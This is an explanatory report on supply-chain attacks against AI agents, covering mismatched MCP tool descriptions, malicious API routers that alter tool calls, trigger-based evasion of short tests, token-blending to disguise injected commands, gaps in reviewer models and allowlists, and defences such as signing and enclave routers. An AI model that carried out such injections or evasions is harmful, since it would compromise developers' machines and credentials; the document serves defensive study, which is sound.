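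The most common problem was a description that overstated what the code could do. One tool was described as a weather forecaster but looked up exchange rates. Other mismatches were more dangerous. A trading tool was supposed to ask the user for confirmation, according to its description, but the code sent the order immediately. Another was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside company. The developers may have forgotten to update the descriptions, but the user's documents still leave the machine.

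In a test on 400 real tools, the checker found 192 of 197 mismatches and wrongly flagged 8 of 203 accurate descriptions. Almost half of the test tools had mismatches, a much higher share than in the full collection. If the checker wrongly flagged accurate descriptions at the same rate in the full collection, about 600 of the 1,907 mismatches it reported would be false alarms.

Zha and colleagues looked for flaws that an outsider could exploit in non-malicious servers. Their program examined 10,121 servers and reported 27,123 possible flaws. They tried to reproduce 150 of these, from a sample of 100 servers, and succeeded with 124, or 83%. The test measures how often a report is correct, but not how many flaws the program missed.

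Nearly a third of the reports involved several tools that were dangerous only in combination. For example, a server might have one tool that runs commands but blocks any that delete files, and another that saves text to disk. An attacker who can influence the agent, perhaps through a customer's email, could get it to save a blocked command in a script and then run the script. The first tool would allow this because it checks only the command it receives, which is now just the script's name. A reviewer who looked at each tool separately could reasonably approve both.

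### Which remedies would have helped

Verifying publishers would have worked well against postmark-mcp, because Postmark didn't publish it. The shop's team could have discovered this by looking for the package in Postmark's documentation. However, verifying a publisher's identity doesn't show that the publisher is honest. Koi noted that the developer appeared to use a real name and had a history of legitimate projects. Teams can't rely on their own judgement of unfamiliar authors either. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites user studies by Song and colleagues in which many participants struggled to identify malicious MCP servers.

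Approving a tool offers little protection if its author can change it later. Researchers call such a change a rug pull. In March 2026, *MCP-38* reported that agent software didn't alert users when a tool's definition changed. Plugins can have the same weakness. In laboratory tests for *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added new commands to trusted plugins through updates, and the agent software ran them without asking for approval again.

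Agent software could save a hash of each tool's description and ask the user again if the description changes. A registry could do the same for its listings. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the official MCP registry for 89 days as it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers, and found that only 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. That share excludes servers that joined during the 30 days and counts repeated changes only once. The full workload was about 39 changed descriptions a day in the last 30 days of the study, which a scanner could easily handle. Bharti recommends checking each description when it changes and regularly checking the full registry, because checking only the servers that changed most in the past would miss most new changes.

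But those descriptions are short registry summaries, and the tools behind them change more often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that later versions of servers had modified 32.5% of their original tools and removed another 22.1%. A team with dozens of tools would often be asked to approve changes and might soon stop reading the requests.

Checking descriptions would also have missed the postmark-mcp attack, since the harmful line was in the code. To catch it, the team would have had to pin the package to one version and compare the code before each update, which was feasible because the program was small and only one line changed. The team can't do this with a server that another company hosts, because they can't see the code and the description may stay the same. Any improvement to the protocol itself could also take years to reach everyone. MCP had a major revision in 2026, but *Remote MCP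 Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) notes that MCP's rules set no date for retiring the older versions.

Narrow permissions limit what a malicious tool can steal. An email server can't read SSH keys if it runs in a container without the team's files, and it can't search the inbox if its token only allows sending mail. These restrictions would have reduced the harm from most of the ClawHub malware, if the user or agent also ran the "prerequisite" inside the container. They would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which needed only permission to send email, which every email tool must have.

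MCP also lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, so that agent software can ask for approval before risky actions. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) tested 400 randomly chosen servers, of which fewer than half responded properly, and found that 58.8% of the tools lacked these optional labels. Even if every tool had them, developers write the labels themselves, so a dishonest one could label a destructive tool as read-only.

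Many defences have not been tested directly against the attacks they are supposed to stop. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 cases where a source matched a defence to an attack. Only 278 of those cases had a direct test, and strong protection was uncommon.

The shop could avoid much of the problem by having its developers write a short program instead of installing an email tool. The program would send the agent's text through Postmark's official service and take the recipient from the customer's original message. The model could not then choose where the email goes, and no stranger's code would handle the email before it reached Postmark.

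## Services that sit between an application and its model

The shop uses a model to compose its outgoing messages and reaches that model through an API router, which can read the whole conversation. If the shop wrote its own email program, it would not need third-party code to send the messages, but the router would still have access to them.

### Why a router can read everything

People use routers because one key gives access to models from many companies, and because the router can switch to another provider when one fails or becomes too expensive. In some regions, a router may be the only practical way to reach a model. Adding one usually requires changing only the web address to which the application sends its requests.

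That setting is also why encryption doesn't stop the router from reading the shop's messages. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, protects the agent's request from anyone listening between the shop and the router. But the encrypted connection ends at the router, because that is the address the shop chose. The router decrypts the request and sends it to the model provider over a second encrypted connection. The answer comes back the same way, so the router can read both. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that such a service is meant to work this way, so a dishonest operator doesn't have to break into anything.

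A typical request contains the conversation so far, the shop's instructions to the model, descriptions of the agent's tools and the results those tools have returned. For a coding agent, it can also include source files and any passwords in them.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model provider's promise not to keep prompts doesn't cover the router's own logs. OpenRouter, a large commercial router, says it stores prompts and answers only for users who opt in, though it keeps metadata about each request. Users can also exclude providers that train on their data. The researchers didn't test whether providers honour these settings, and ordinary customers can't easily check.

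Routers can also form chains. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a seller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The seller gets it from a wholesaler of keys, the wholesaler uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter passes the request to the company running the model. All four can read and change the traffic, but the developer chose only the seller and can't see the other three. An honest router can't detect whether another one has changed a message.

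### How an altered tool call can look valid

Suppose a customer asks the shop to refund a broken mug that cost £15. The model produces a correct tool call, but the router changes one number before passing it on.

| Field | What the model produced | What the agent received |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | issue_refund | issue_refund |
| Order | 1042 | 1042 |
| Amount | 15.00 | 150.00 |
| Reason | Mug arrived broken | Mug arrived broken |

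The agent software checks that the tool exists and that each field contains the right kind of value. Both amounts are valid numbers, and the agent has no copy of the original to compare against. The model might detect the change later, because the agent usually sends the earlier conversation with each new request. But those requests also go through the router, which could restore the number to 15.00 before they reach the model.

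Attacks on coding agents are more dangerous because these agents can run commands on a developer's computer. A router could replace the address the agent downloads an installer from. It could also swap two letters in the name of a package, so that the agent installs one the attacker has already published. The second change is harder to catch because the package still comes from the usual index.

A router that only copies passwords leaves even less evidence, because every request and answer arrives unchanged.

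### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu (a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods) and online stores hosted by Shopify. They collected another 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes how they tested each router:

1. They registered an account and obtained a key.
2. They ran an agent through the router in an isolated environment, with tasks that normally lead a model to run commands, install packages and handle files.
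3. They carried out every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, changed files and new processes.
4. A separate analysis agent examined anything suspicious and classified it as harmless, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

They also passed Amazon cloud credentials and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet through the routers as bait. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the credentials or the key.

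| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Router changed a tool call to an attacker's command or package | 1 | 8 |
| Router hid such changes behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used the planted Amazon credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50, but it is strong evidence of theft. The Amazon result is also convincing, because the researchers counted a router only if someone used a credential after it had passed through that router. That person could have been the router's operator, another operator further along the chain, or a thief who had broken into either operator's systems. The count would miss thieves who kept a credential for later or recognised it as bait.

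The results don't show whether paying for a router makes it safer. One in 28 is 3.6% and eight in 400 is 2%, but a single case is too little evidence to generalize about paid routers. Even if the 28 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%.

The sample represents the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two open-source templates, sub2api and new-api. Liu and colleagues didn't test OpenRouter, cloud companies' own gateways, or routers available only to businesses or by invitation, so the finding that 2% of routers altered tool calls can't be generalized to all routers. For the shop, the study is a strong reason to avoid an anonymous reseller, but weak evidence about an established company with a contract and a reputation to lose.

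### Why a short test can miss a malicious router

One of the two routers with triggers changed tool calls only after the first 50 requests. If the shop's developers tested this router with ten requests, they would find nothing wrong.

If a router altered one answer in ten at random, a ten-request test would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching it, and a 50-request test would have a 99.5% chance. But both tests would always miss a router that never alters the first 50 answers.

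The shop then starts using the router with the same account. If the agent needs five requests to handle each customer's email, the next 40 requests cover eight emails. The router can start changing tool calls on the ninth email, which might arrive on the first morning.

A test of 60 requests could have exposed this router, but its operator could raise the threshold. The other router altered tool calls only when a coding agent was working on a Rust or Go project with "YOLO mode" on, which lets the agent carry out tool calls without asking for approval. A developer who tested it with a Python project would never have seen an altered call.

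Liu and colleagues' own tests had the same weakness. The researchers acknowledge that other routers in the sample may have had triggers that the tests never activated, so the count of nine is a minimum.

### Honest routers that depend on stolen access

An honest router operator may still expose customers' data by buying model access from someone else. Liu and colleagues studied this by leaving their own model access where resellers were likely to find it.

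The researchers first leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators share keys. People used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In at least one session, the researchers could see several other credentials. They couldn't always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of resellers had used the key.

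The researchers then set up decoy relays with known flaws or weak passwords on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Many were probably automatic scans, but some operators then used the decoys to serve other people's coding agents. The decoys processed about two billion tokens and received 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines.

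An attacker running the decoys could have inserted commands into all 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the agent was running tool calls without approval, so an altered command would probably have run immediately. The developers probably did not know that their code was passing through the researchers' machines, since they would have configured only the first router in the chain.

The 91% figure describes people whose traffic ended up on insecure relays, and they may be less cautious than other developers. The researchers say they kept only aggregate data and scrambled identifiers from these sessions, but a criminal could have set up the same relays and kept everything.

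### What four coding agents did with altered answers

Liu and colleagues also built their own router and used it to send altered tool calls to the agent programs Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw. None of the programs checked whether the calls had come from the model unchanged. Nearly all the altered calls arrived in a form the programs would accept, but the test didn't measure how many the programs would have run.

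In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running hostile code, adding bugs, stealing private data and attacking the software supply chain. They tried each call on three real programming tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs per setup.

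A model can answer the same question differently each time, which would make it hard to tell what the router had changed. The researchers therefore recorded a normal run of each task and replayed the model's answers from the recording, with one alteration in each run. They used four levels of alteration:

1. The router throws away the model's answer and sends only the malicious call.
2. It keeps the answer and adds the malicious call at the end. The agent still does the work the developer asked for.
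3. It adds the call and has a language model rewrite the explanation, so that the harmful action sounds like part of the task.
4. It generates a new answer one token at a time. For each token, the router runs the model twice, once with the ordinary task and once with extra text that includes the attacker's call, and combines the two sets of probabilities. If p is the ordinary probability of a token and q is its probability with the attacker's text, the router uses 0.75q + 0.25p. The answer reads naturally and has no visible join between old and new text.

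The fourth level needs the model's full probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. An operator running an open-weight model on its own machines could do it more easily.

With approvals turned off, none of the four agents blocked a malicious call at any level. The researchers then tried some of the agents' more restrictive modes, and these didn't block any either. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to let the agent read files without changing them. This restriction was an instruction to the model, so it had no effect on a call that the router added after the model answered. Some agents could ask a model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same router.

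The study left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, because human decisions would have complicated the comparison, so the results don't show whether manual approval helps. A developer might well refuse an unexplained command to download a script, but would probably accept a package name with two letters swapped.

The quality of the work would have given developers little reason to suspect the router. In a test with four models at the first level, the agent's task completion rate fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

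### Allowlists and model review

Fu and colleagues tried two further defences with Claude Code. The first was an allowlist, which let a command through only if every web domain and package it named was approved. The second had a separate model review each proposed action. That model connected directly to its provider, so the router couldn't alter its verdict.

| What the router did | Malicious calls the allowlist blocked | Malicious calls the four reviewing models blocked |
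|---|---:|---:|
| Replaced the answer | 34.9% | 49.9–64.4% |
| Added a call | 44.1% | 40.3–51.1% |
| Added a call and rewrote the explanation | 31.1% | 41.5–51.8% |
| Generated a new answer | 30.8% | 39.1–50.8% |

All four reviewers caught more attacks when the router had replaced the whole answer than when it had left some of the genuine work in place. They also never examined the agent's "Edit" actions, which change existing files, so the 49 edits among the 400 malicious calls (about 12%) bypassed them.

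Both defences also blocked harmless actions. When the router replaced the answer, the allowlist blocked 419 malicious calls and 231 harmless ones, so about a third of the calls it blocked were harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most selective reviewer, and between 9% and 14% of the actions it blocked were harmless. With Kimi-2.7 Code as the reviewer, the share reached 53% at the third level.

These percentages depend heavily on which attacks the researchers chose to write. A quarter of the samples quietly added a bug to a file, which usually gives a list of approved domains and packages nothing to check. Real attackers may use a different mix. The study also used only three programming tasks and tried each combination once.

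Liu and colleagues got a much better result with a similar defence they call a policy gate. It blocked all 1,000 malicious commands in their test and wrongly blocked 1% of 1,000 harmless ones. But every malicious command either downloaded something from an unapproved domain or installed an unapproved package, and the gate was built to stop exactly those actions. When the researchers assumed an attacker who knew about the gate, it blocked nothing. Such an attacker could host the harmful file on an approved domain, or first place a script on the computer and later run it with an innocent-looking command.

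A gate that checks only domains misses a swapped package name, so it also needs a list of approved packages. It should also block a command whenever the check fails. Crosley notes that Claude Code lets developers add such a check, but a check that crashes or times out doesn't block the command by default.

The shop's support agent is easier to protect than a coding agent because it has only a few tools. The developers could make the refund program reject any amount larger than the order's price. That check would stop the £150 refund whether the router, the model or a dishonest customer caused it. But it wouldn't stop a router from refunding £15 to someone who hadn't asked for it.

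### Looking for unusual tool calls

A less rigid defence scores each tool call on features such as risky command patterns or unusually random text. Liu and colleagues' version flagged 89% of plainly altered commands, but only about half of those with swapped packages or hidden triggers. It also wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, which would mean about 13 false alarms a day for an agent making 200 tool calls. With the false-alarm rate held to 1%, the method caught 43.5% of the plain attacks and almost none of the swapped packages.

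With a log of every request and answer, the shop can find out after an attack which sessions used a bad router and which passwords need replacing, though the log doesn't prevent the attack. An entry in the researchers' log took up about 1.26 kilobytes, so 200 entries a day would need about a quarter of a megabyte. The shop should remove passwords before saving the log and store it somewhere the router can't reach.

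Liu and colleagues tested all these defences on artificial examples rather than on traffic from the malicious routers they had found. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out that the defences all examine the call that reached the agent and can't establish what the model originally produced.

### Signed answers and exposed secrets

The model provider could solve that problem by signing its answers, much as email services sign messages so that recipients can detect changes. In Liu and colleagues' proposal, the agent would send a fresh random value with its request. The provider would sign that value together with the name of the model, the tool call and the reason the answer ended. Before acting, the agent would check the signature with the provider's public key.

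If a router changed £15 to £150, the check would fail, because the router couldn't sign the altered answer without the provider's private key. The random value would stop the router from reusing a signed answer to an earlier request. A more secure connection to the router wouldn't prevent either attack, since it would only confirm that the agent had reached the router it chose.

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. Providers would have to agree on a format, and routers that translate between companies' formats would have to pass on the signed part unchanged. Signing seems practical, but users can't introduce it themselves.

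Xie and colleagues note that such signatures cover only the response. A router could therefore add an instruction to the shop's request, perhaps to approve larger refunds. If the model followed it, the provider's signature on the harmful tool call would still be valid. If the provider also signed a fingerprint of the request it received, the agent could check that against the request it sent and detect the change.

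Even signed responses wouldn't protect secrets, because the router reads the shop's request before the provider receives it, and copying a password doesn't change the message. The agent could receive a validly signed answer while the router's operator was already using the shop's credentials. To keep the router from reading the request, the shop would have to encrypt it so that only the provider or another trusted system could decrypt it.

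### A router in sealed hardware

Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS to provide such a system without requiring the model provider to change anything. It uses an enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Only the small program that handles the text of requests and answers runs in the enclave. The operator's ordinary software still manages accounts and billing but doesn't receive the text.

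The user has to know which program is running in the enclave before sending it anything:

1. The operator publishes the program's source code and records its fingerprint in a public log. The user, or a coding agent working for the user, reads the code, builds the program and confirms that the fingerprint matches.
2. At the start of each session, a small program on the user's computer asks the enclave to identify itself. The enclave returns its fingerprint in a statement signed through the hardware platform.
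3. If the fingerprint is wrong, the user's program sends nothing. If it is right, it sends the request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
4. The enclave passes the request unchanged to one of a fixed set of providers and returns the provider's answer unchanged.

In tests, the main attacks from Liu and colleagues' study all worked on an ordinary router, but AEGIS blocked them. A hidden trigger no longer matters if the operator can't change the text. The operator can still refuse to forward a request, but can't pass off an altered answer as genuine.

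AEGIS added little delay. The median was 5.7 milliseconds for a short request, compared with 3.7 for the same relay outside an enclave, while a model typically takes about a second to answer. A four-megabyte request took an extra 183 milliseconds.

The fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe, so the user has to trust the published code. Xie and colleagues kept the critical part to 851 lines so people could realistically check it. When they planted ten flaws, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. A careful attacker might hide a flaw better than the researchers did.

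AEGIS still lets the operator see how long messages are and when each piece of an answer arrives, and the researchers warn that an observer can sometimes reconstruct text from such patterns. They excluded physical attacks on the hardware and dishonest model providers from their analysis. The operator still owns the account at the model provider, so if the provider keeps logs that account owners can read, the operator might find customers' messages in them. If AEGIS forwards a request to an ordinary router such as OpenRouter, one of the services the researchers tested it with, that router can read the text.

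The biggest obstacle is that operators have to choose to install AEGIS. Someone who makes money by stealing credentials through a cheap router has no reason to install it. But an honest operator could use it to give customers evidence of good behaviour, and a cautious company could refuse to use any router without that evidence.

### When a team runs its own router

The shop could avoid unknown operators by running LiteLLM on its own server, but it would then have to protect the router's stored keys. The March package compromise showed one way to lose them. The attackers used a stolen publishing token, though Liu and colleagues wrongly describe the attack as dependency confusion, a trick involving package names. A flaw in the router can also expose keys, even if the package is genuine.

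CVE-2026-84377 was a flaw of this kind. A LiteLLM server keeps the real keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, and gives each user a "virtual" key that works only on that server. A team can then limit one person's spending or cancel their access without replacing the real keys.

But a request could also specify the address LiteLLM used to reach the model. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), any logged-in user could enter their own server's address, and LiteLLM would send the request there with the real provider key. The user could then copy the key and use it without the limits on their virtual key. The flaw could also make LiteLLM contact private services on the company's internal network.

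LiteLLM checked requests against a list of forbidden settings to prevent this, but the list was incomplete and the check missed settings placed inside other parts of a request. LiteLLM's developers had fixed a smaller version of the same problem in April, in which a forbidden setting could be placed inside another setting that the check overlooked.

The flaw has a "medium" severity score of 6.5 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs a valid login. That score seems fair for a four-person team whose members know each other, but it understates the danger for a company that gives virtual keys to hundreds of customers or contractors, any of whom could have taken the real keys. The login requirement also offers little protection on a server that accepts a default master key, as some in Wiz's scan did.

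As of 1 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), an entry from a service that tracks software flaws, showed no evidence of attacks exploiting the flaw. An attack could be hard to spot because the proxy would make the call itself and a thief could use the copied key elsewhere.

LiteLLM's developers released fixes for nine release lines between 9 and 11 August, about two weeks before publishing their advisory. OSV's record lists only versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 as fixed, so a tool that relies on it could wrongly report 1.95.1 as vulnerable. Installing a fixed version is the dependable remedy. The advisory also suggests turning off a setting that lets users supply their own connection details, but Crosley found in the code of one affected version that this setting was already off by default and that the faulty check ran only when it was off.

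Updating the server doesn't protect a key that someone has already copied. If anyone the team doesn't fully trust had a virtual key while the old version was running, the team should replace the provider keys and check the server's logs for connections to unfamiliar addresses.

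## Checking where models and software come from

Model providers don't yet sign their answers, but developers can run similar checks on the files they download. These checks address four questions, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

| Question | Methods | What can still be wrong if the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the same file as before? | Hashes, lockfiles, fixed revisions | The first copy was already malicious |
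| Who published it? | Signatures | The publisher is dishonest, or a thief controls its account |
| Which source and process produced it? | Build provenance | Hostile code ran inside the genuine build |
| Is it safe? | Scanners, code review, trial runs in isolation | The attack is one that nobody recognised |

Hashes and signatures let the shop's team examine a file once and know later that it is running the same one. They cannot establish whether the file is safe, which is what the team cares about most.

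### Pinning a file or a model

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to make a second file that matches. To keep using a file it has examined, the team can take three steps:

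1. Compute the hash of the examined copy and save it in the project's settings.
2. Compute the hash again whenever a server downloads the file.
3. Stop if the two differ.

A hash copied from the download page is weaker, because an attacker who controls the page can change it along with the file.

For packages, a lockfile does this automatically. It records the exact version and hash of every package, including those that other packages bring in. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack that can happen without one, which researchers at SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026. They used a harmless script that named a dependency but not its version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious version of the dependency didn't exist yet. The attacker could publish it later, and the script would install it the next time it ran.

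Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository, which developers also use for source code. Every saved state of the repository has a commit ID, a hash that depends on the files and their history. Loading software normally requests the main branch, which holds whatever the publisher saved last. If the team instead requests the commit ID of the version it examined, it will keep getting the same files, including the chat template, even if the publisher replaces them as Mir2k did. A version label is less reliable because someone with access to the repository can move it to a different commit, as the Trivy attackers did.

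Pinning a commit also protects against namespace reuse. An attacker who registered BrightLab's abandoned name couldn't create a different model with the old commit ID, so the shop's download would fail. If a model loads custom code from a second repository, the team has to pin a commit in that repository separately.

### How model signing works

A saved hash is no help with a model the team has never used, but a signature can at least show who published it. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it treats all of a model's files as one unit:

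1. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file and writes the names and hashes in a list called a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with a private key.
3. It saves the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The user's software computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

The user also needs to know whose key it is. Publishers can sign with keys they already have or use Sigstore, a free signing system that spares them from guarding a private key for years. The publisher logs in through an existing account, such as a Google account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that account, and records the signature in a public log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users who check a model have to state which identity they expect and which company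 vouches for that identity.

An impostor could pass a signature check that doesn't confirm who signed. The attacker behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have signed the fake with their own account, and the signature would have been valid even though it wasn't OpenAI's.

### How many models carry signatures

There doesn't seem to be a recent count of signed models on Hugging Face. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) covered the site but predates the OpenSSF model-signing format. It found that requiring signatures increases their number and that dedicated tools improve their quality.

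Some hubs have made signing automatic. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle that signs models as their authors upload them. Signatures only protect users if someone checks them, and checking seems to be less common than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual.

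*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and configuration files that people expect to edit. An attacker can then add instructions to the chat template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole folder, which the OpenSSF format allows, would prevent this.

GGUF files are harder to check. A laboratory may sign its full-precision weights, but the shop will probably download a smaller, quantised version that a volunteer made from them. The volunteer can sign that version to prove who made it, but a dishonest volunteer could alter the model while quantising it and sign the result. To detect that, somebody has to repeat the quantisation and compare the hashes.

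Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether an outsider could do this for the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None of the 198 repositories recorded all the details an outsider would need. GGUF has no field for the software environment that produced the file, so every file fails that part of the test, which makes the result look worse than it is.

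For four repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the missing precision chosen for each tensor. They could then reproduce seven of eight files exactly. The compiler setting affects how a computer rounds numbers, which can change the stored weights. Publishers could agree on one setting with almost no loss of quality. But an exact match would show only that the volunteer had quantised the weights honestly, since malicious original weights could be reproduced just as exactly.

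### Build provenance and short-lived tokens

For ordinary software, the equivalent question is whether a package was built from its public source code. A standard called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far users can trust the record of a package's origin, known as its provenance. At build level 1, the record only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service has to produce and sign it. At level 3, the service also has to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing credentials.

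Level 2 is enough to expose a package that attackers built elsewhere, such as the March LiteLLM releases, but only if the user's software requires the record.

Package indexes have also reduced the need for long-lived publishing tokens, which attackers can steal and use months later. With trusted publishing, a project's maintainers register with the index which repository and release task may publish its packages. When the task runs, the build service gives it a short-lived token that proves its identity, and the index accepts the upload. The pipeline doesn't have to store a permanent token, so an attack like the one on LiteLLM in March becomes harder. An attacker who gets into the pipeline while it is running can still steal the temporary token.

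### How the TanStack worm got valid provenance

That happened on 11 May 2026 to TanStack, which publishes popular JavaScript libraries for building websites. The attack was part of Mini Shai-Hulud, the campaign that also infected Mistral's Python package. TanStack's *Postmortem* traces the attack to three weaknesses that endangered the release process only in combination.

1. An automated task measured how a proposed change would affect the size of TanStack's packages. To do so, it ran code from outsiders' proposals, much like the tasks that attackers had exploited at Trivy and Nx. The developers had tried to limit the task to reading the repository.
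2. The limit didn't cover the build cache, a store of downloaded packages that saves time on later builds. The attacker's code put malicious files in the cache under the name that the release task would look for. Two minutes later, the attacker removed the changes from the proposal and closed it, but the files stayed in the cache.
3. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release task. The task loaded the cache and ran the malicious files. They read the temporary publishing token from the build machine's memory and uploaded packages directly to npm.

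The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. Each version stole cloud, GitHub and other credentials from any machine that installed it. The malware was a worm that also looked for packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them.

The TanStack packages had valid provenance. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the records correctly named TanStack's repository, its release task and GitHub's build service. A user who checked the packages' origin would have correctly concluded that they came from the expected place.

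The records couldn't show that the build had used clean files or that TanStack's developers had meant to publish anything. The release task skipped its own publishing step because the malware had broken the project's tests, but by then the malware could publish by itself. Both runs ended with the status "failure", which ordinary provenance checks don't examine. SLSA says an alert for packages published during failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes.

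Some reports said that the packages had level 3 provenance, which would have made the attack much more damaging to the standard. SLSA's maintainers say that npm's records reach only level 2, and that level 3 would have blocked this route because it forbids one build from planting files in a cache that another uses. They have an interest in defending their standard, but the argument is sound, because the outsider's code would not have reached the release build without the poisoned cache. Level 3 doesn't make the source code or the build instructions trustworthy, though. Developers on GitHub currently reach it by using a shared workflow, so they have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

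Version 1.2 of the standard also has a Source Track, which covers records of how code entered a repository and who reviewed it. Those records would have done little to stop the TanStack attack, because the developers never accepted the malicious proposal and their main source code stayed clean.

Independent rebuilding would have been more useful. In this method, another organisation builds the package from the same source on its own machines and compares the result with the published package. That organisation wouldn't have used TanStack's cache, so its packages would have differed from the malicious ones. The method works only if untampered builds of the same source are identical. Liu and Tsai report that in continuous tests, this is already true of more than 96% of packages in one version of Debian, a Linux system.

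An outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes after the last upload. TanStack had no alerts of its own for new releases, and it couldn't withdraw most of the packages because npm doesn't let publishers remove versions that other packages depend on. TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to remove them, and people could still install them until then.

TanStack later purged its caches and restructured the task that ran outsiders' code. It also considered accepting proposed changes only by invitation, Masiero reported in *After cyberattacks*. That would keep out attackers, but also volunteers, on whom open-source projects depend. GitHub's fix helps more projects at once. It closed the attack's direct route into the cache on 26 June, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* (2026).

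### Two infected devices at OpenAI

The worm infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days later, that the malware had stolen a limited number of credentials from source code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had misused the credentials, reached customer data or changed its software. It had hired an outside firm to help investigate, but the published account is the company's own.

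The repositories also contained certificates for signing OpenAI's apps. Someone with such a certificate could sign a fake ChatGPT app so that it appeared to come from OpenAI. OpenAI replaced its certificates and found no malware signed with the old ones.

On a Mac, an attacker would also have needed notarisation, Apple's check of apps distributed outside its store. OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarisations under the old certificate. It then gave Mac users until 12 June to update, because cancelling the certificate immediately could have stopped them from opening newly downloaded copies of the genuine apps.

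OpenAI had been introducing a rule against installing very new packages since March, when attackers published malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library. The two devices hadn't received the rule yet. OpenAI says the rule would have prevented the download, which is credible because the downloaded packages were only minutes or hours old.

### Lists of components

After an attack like this, a company first has to find out whether it installed one of the packages. A component list, often called a software bill of materials, records what a program contains. Versions for AI systems can also include models and datasets. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, and CycloneDX has a list type for machine learning called ML-BOM.

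With a complete list, the shop's team could search for "TanStack" and find out in seconds whether it was installed. The list needs exact versions, because most releases of an affected package are harmless. A list of what is installed now can miss a malicious version that someone has since replaced, so the team should keep the older lists.

A component list contains only claims, and a publisher could name the wrong base model, by mistake or on purpose. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif points out that CycloneDX and SPDX describe a model's history but provide no cryptographic way to verify it. Hashes can tie the list to particular files, and a signature can show who wrote it, but neither ensures that the description is accurate.

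A list made before deployment also misses any package that an agent installs later.

### Waiting before installing a new release

OpenAI's rule relies on other people finding malicious releases quickly. Several package managers, including npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv, offer a waiting period, or cooldown, which makes them ignore any version younger than a chosen age.

A one-day wait would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases of March and October, since PyPI blocked them all within three hours. Waiting is less reliable against attacks that take longer to notice. The malicious version of postmark-mcp may have been on npm for as long as eight days, so a seven-day wait could have ended just before it disappeared.

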